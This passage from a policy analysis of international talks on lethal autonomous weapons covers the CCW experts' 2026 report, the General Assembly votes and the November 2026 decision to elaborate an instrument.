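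Ireland had proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected, citing air defence, where missiles may arrive within seconds and leave no time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but held that it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This standard answers Singapore's objection, since the crew of an air-defence gun can decide in advance where, when and at what it may fire.

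A more consequential disagreement was over whether the listed measures were obligations or options. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, even if the details vary. It also joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which was no longer in the draft. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations, or as obligations that all had to be met together. By 3 September, the words "as feasible" had appeared in the neighbouring paragraph on context. Sri Lanka warned that they turned a legal duty into an operational preference, and Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the measures as an "optional menu".

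The adopted report also refers to a narrower body of law than earlier drafts, which required compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch describes the final scope as IHL only. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes In den Bosch's own summary, which uses the somewhat broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". Under either wording, the text offers little on police use of autonomous weapons outside war.

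### What the adopted characterisation covers

The adopted report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components operating together. The combination must be capable of finding, choosing and attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari considers this wording a mixed success.

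Sari starts with the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". Functional integration implied that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the system. In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together much more loosely. In a network, one drone may detect a vehicle, a distant computer classify it and the nearest launcher fire. The combination may differ from one strike to the next, and it may not be possible to determine in advance which devices make up the weapon.

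The word "capable" widens the category further. On Sari's literal reading, sensors and computers might count as parts of an autonomous weapon only because they could contribute to its targeting, and states might then have to put them through a weapons review. It is unclear whether governments intended this. The reading goes slightly beyond the text, since the combination must be able to engage a target, and a sensor cannot do that alone. But a legal adviser would still have to decide which components to include in a review, and the adopted wording gives less help with that than the old wording did.

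Before the adoption, In den Bosch tried to prevent the condition about loss of life from being read as excluding weapons aimed at equipment. He recorded that "capable of" governs the whole phrase, including the manner of engagement, so the test is what a system can do, not what its designers built it for. A drone with an explosive warhead that hunts empty radar stations would therefore count, because the warhead could kill. A device that could only jam or entangle another drone probably would not. A speaker from Nottingham University had objected to a draft of the paragraph, arguing that IHL gives no reason to single out weapons that kill, because it protects civilian objects as well as civilian lives.

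The chair also recorded an understanding that a system stays within the characterisation if people give it a category of targets and it determines which objects to strike. This may prove more important than any of the points above. The text treats a "specific group of targets" differently, meaning a group that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The characterisation therefore appears to exclude a munition sent against a tank column that scouts have already found, but to include the same munition if it is sent to strike any tanks in the valley.

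### Radars, trucks and people

Before the last session, the ICRC had asked for two additions. The first was a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC cited the December draft as a precedent for this restriction, although that draft used the looser phrase "military objects".

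The ICRC added to its earlier reasons for protecting people from these weapons, warning that police forces might adopt them and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. The group appears to have adopted neither provision. In den Bosch's account of the agreed elements mentions neither, and on 3 September Stop Killer Robots was still calling for later negotiations to include the ban on anti-personnel systems.

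This difference is clearest with a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its sensors detect a matching target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one over a fixed area for two hours. The commander can recall it, and it cannot change its own mission, but the commander does not know which particular objects it will find.

*Military radars.* Both sets of rules would allow this attack if the commander is confident that the munition will not mistake an airport's radar for a military one, and that no strike will cause excessive harm to people nearby. A military radar is a military objective by nature and will remain one for the two hours. The ICRC's two additions would require nothing more, but its full position would also keep the munition out of areas where there are civilians.

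The ICRC's restriction would rule out a target profile that matches trucks in general, because most trucks become military objectives only through their use. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the strike. Under the adopted text, the commander could send the munition if there were good grounds to expect that every truck in the area would be a lawful target throughout the two hours. That might be true on a closed supply road in a desert, but not on a highway that farmers and refugees also use, where existing law would already forbid the attack.

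The ICRC would forbid this attack on people everywhere, even if the area contained only enemy soldiers. The adopted text has no such rule, but it would forbid the attack if the munition could not spare civilians, the wounded and those surrendering. A government confident in its sensors, or in its knowledge of who was in the area, could still conclude that the attack was lawful, and the text would not require it to convince anyone else first.

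The adopted text leaves the decision about trucks and people to the judgement of the state using the weapon, as existing law does. The ICRC's additions would replace some of that judgement with a rule that other governments could apply without knowing how good the sensors were, though they would still need to find out the munition's target profile.

### A basis for negotiation

The group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. Austria said afterwards that the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

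Supporters of a treaty nevertheless accepted the text as a starting point. The ICRC had called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations but insisted that a treaty would need its two additions. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the elements, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the session, Human Rights Watch reported 76 states, including 70 of the 128 parties. That was a majority of the parties, but under the consensus rule a majority could not start negotiations.

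Some governments that accepted the report did not want it to lead to a treaty. Turkey declared that the elements created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Russia welcomed the report the following week but saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The report recommends that the review conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue.

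## The General Assembly votes, the 2026 deadline and the Geneva decision, 2023 to November 2026

The experts finished their report in 2026, the year that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named as the deadline for a treaty. He had called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and "politically unacceptable", according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). In July 2023, in the policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, he proposed that governments conclude a binding instrument by 2026. It would ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate all the others. Under this two-tier approach, the ban would cover only weapons that met both conditions, much like the ban in *Draft Protocol VI*.

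That October Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the deadline in their *Joint call by the UN Secretary General and the President*. It accepts that the general rules of IHL already apply, but argues that states can interpret them differently and that new rules should "clarify and strengthen existing law". Neither leader had the power to open negotiations, but delegates kept citing the date. Two years later several raised it at a meeting described in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

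### Four votes in New York

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution, of which Switzerland was a lead sponsor, asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the challenges that autonomous weapons raise and "on the role of humans in the use of force" (quoted in Switzerland's reply, 2024). He was to report to the Assembly's next session with all the views annexed.

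The resolution did not limit what an army could build or use, and could not have done so, because Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Supporters of a treaty valued the Assembly because it decides by majority, so Russia could vote against a report but could not prevent one. The Assembly also includes all 193 UN members, compared with 128 parties to the CCW, and can discuss policing and human rights as well as war.

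The Assembly can also adopt a treaty that states have blocked under a consensus rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, and within days the Assembly adopted it by a vote. That precedent gave governments content with the CCW a reason to be wary of even a modest resolution.

Guterres published the report, A/79/88, in the summer of 2024 and used it to repeat the call for a treaty by 2026. The governments that submitted views did not all agree. Japan wrote that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, but it wanted the CCW to write "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, summarises that submission.

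In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution convened two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, where participants could discuss the report but not negotiate. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group of experts in Geneva, briefed the participants and read out the group's mandate. He called it a "carefully crafted formula" in the speech, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

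The New York track then lost momentum. The 2025 resolution only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without saying where or in what form. Stop Killer Robots called this extremely disappointing, though it recognised that the sponsors wanted to support the experts' group in its final year rather than compete with it.

The drafts go first to the First Committee, where every member has a vote. The table gives the votes at that stage.

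| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Further exchanges among states | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | That the CCW move to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

Russia voted against all four. The United States switched to voting against in 2025, when the draft was less demanding than either earlier draft, so the wording is unlikely to have been the reason. The Trump administration had taken office that January. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the administration vowed in its 2025 National Security Strategy that America would dominate autonomous weapons.

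On 29 October 2026 the committee voted on a stronger text, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, and China abstained. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, took the result as evidence of broad political support for international controls. The vote does show that support, but "an instrument" need not be a treaty, so a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote in favour. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states that support a binding instrument. The committee's vote is a recommendation to the full Assembly, which usually takes up the committee's drafts in December.

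### Rival mandates

On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal "with even greater urgency", ABC News reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. They asked for the ICRC's two bans. There was no longer time to finish a treaty that year. In the appeal, which the ICRC published, they called the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November "the clearest path available" towards a decision to negotiate one.

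Governments came to the conference with very different ideas of what the experts' group should do next. The table compares the main written proposals with what the conference adopted, using details from 日本時事新聞.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
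| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states argued that governments should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating rather than hold another round of discussion. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, circulated the two-year version on 23 October. It kept the goal of a protocol and gave hesitant governments more time.

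In a working paper of 4 November, the United States repeated its case against new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Ratification delayed the protocol on blinding lasers, which was adopted in October 1995 and came into force only in July 1998. But under the American timetable, the first version of the guidelines might appear a year after Peru's draft protocol, which would remove much of the advantage in speed.

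Several European governments wanted to leave the legal status wholly or partly open. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" rather than a protocol, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, so the opposition was wider than the five votes against in New York.

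### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda that day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, had to move the talks into informal sessions.

Supporters of a treaty appeared to be doing well halfway through the week, when Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. A clear majority backed Peru's proposal.

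*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to that proposal. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight this became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one containing "binding and non-binding elements".

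At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer specified the instrument's legal status. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone from the draft. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

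Løvold writes from a pro-treaty standpoint, and the claims about Russia rest on what delegates said outside a closed room. The official record does not name the states that objected. Thöni confirmed part of the story. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he told AFP some countries had rejected "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". Russia seems to have forced the last deletions. The United States did not get the five years or the explicitly voluntary text it wanted, but it avoided any commitment to a binding one.

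### What the conference adopted

The conference endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed in September and gave the group two more years. The group must elaborate, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its report, due at the parties' annual meeting in 2028, will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

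The group will meet for ten days a year, with its first session from 1 to 5 March 2027. The convention's small support unit will get one more full-time post to help with the work.

The 2023 mandate allowed the group to draft only "elements" of an instrument, but under the new one it can write the instrument itself. A single party can still block the text, the recommendation that it be binding, or the adoption of the protocol. The decision also does not mention prohibitions. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which it allows under regulation. A state that opposes new bans could accept this two-tier reading, because its prohibitions would cover weapons that the law already forbids.

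Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but was encouraged by the overwhelming number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it offered no clear path to a binding instrument.

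The Swiss assessment is defensible if the alternative was no mandate at all, which seems to have been a real possibility at two in the morning. But the campaigners are right when the outcome is measured against Guterres's deadline, because 2026 will end without formal negotiations on the treaty he wanted concluded by then.

### Going elsewhere

Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. The idea had come up before, in December 2021, when the previous review conference failed to open negotiations. Amnesty International UK said then that a powerful minority was blocking the majority, as had happened before the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Supporters of a treaty nevertheless continued the talks in Geneva for another five years.

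Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. In August Stop Killer Robots put the threshold at 65 parties and counted 66 that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, so there may be enough votes to convene one. But Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus, so the majority could start the talks and still be unable to finish them.

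Governments avoided this problem with landmines and cluster munitions by negotiating treaties outside the CCW. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa that October, and they signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997. In 2006 the CCW's parties refused to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. Norway opened separate talks in February 2007, and governments adopted a treaty banning them in May 2008. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty.

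The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions changed a good deal even though the United States and some other governments did not join. More than 160 states joined the landmine ban, and its parties have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. By the end of 2023, the parties to the cluster munition treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks. The landmine ban also had some influence on governments outside it. In 2014 the United States gave up anti-personnel mines everywhere except the Korean peninsula, although a later administration dropped that policy in 2020.

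The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia has used both weapons on a large scale, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty after years as members. They cited the threat from Russia, which has never been bound by the treaty. Lithuania also left the cluster munition treaty that year. Swissinfo counts the landmine withdrawals among several recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament.

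That is a bad sign for an autonomous weapons treaty that the main military powers don't join. Landmines were cheap, old and of secondary importance to most modern armies, while the United States and its rivals regard autonomy as central to future wars. Much of the good the earlier treaties did also came from tasks that were easy to measure, such as destroying stocks and clearing contaminated land. A ban on autonomous weapons would involve fewer such tasks, because what is banned may be only software.

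A ban on autonomous weapons would have one advantage over the landmine ban, which came after armies had laid mines by the million. Few states yet have a large arsenal of autonomous weapons that target people, so most would give up less by joining. A treaty could also stop its members from making or exporting the weapons, and it would give critics a standard for judging states that stay out. Those benefits are worth having, but they would do little to restrain Russia or the United States in a war.

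### The case for staying

日本時事新聞 argues for remaining in the CCW from Japan's position. North Korea and Russia voted against the October resolution and China abstained. If Japan joined a protocol that none of them accepted, the protocol would bind Japan's forces but not its neighbours' weapons. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has called this kind of choice a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Each government might be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to keep them.

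This is a strong reason to want the powers in a treaty, but a weaker one for waiting for them in a forum where they can refuse a treaty indefinitely. The CCW last produced a new protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left after wars. The CCW's defenders can answer that the United States dropped its objection to the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, and that even a non-binding text accepted by the United States and Russia might affect more weapons than a strict treaty that both ignore. But such a text would only have that effect if it called for something the two countries would not have done anyway, and in September both worked to remove such provisions.

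The General Assembly could convene negotiations by majority vote while the experts continue in Geneva. The prospect of losing control of the subject might make the objectors more flexible, but parallel talks would divide the time of small delegations. Some of the 163 states that voted for talks within the CCW would probably not vote for talks outside it. Stop Killer Robots said in August that the choice of forum mattered less than starting negotiations.

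Both sides cite the spread of military AI. Stop Killer Robots sees the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and reports linking other military AI to civilian deaths in Gaza and Iran, as reasons to negotiate quickly. Governments that expect to face such weapons see the same developments as a reason not to accept limits alone. The evidence from Ukraine is disputed. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes both armies using AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack, while the Newswav article says the robots there "remain firmly under human control".
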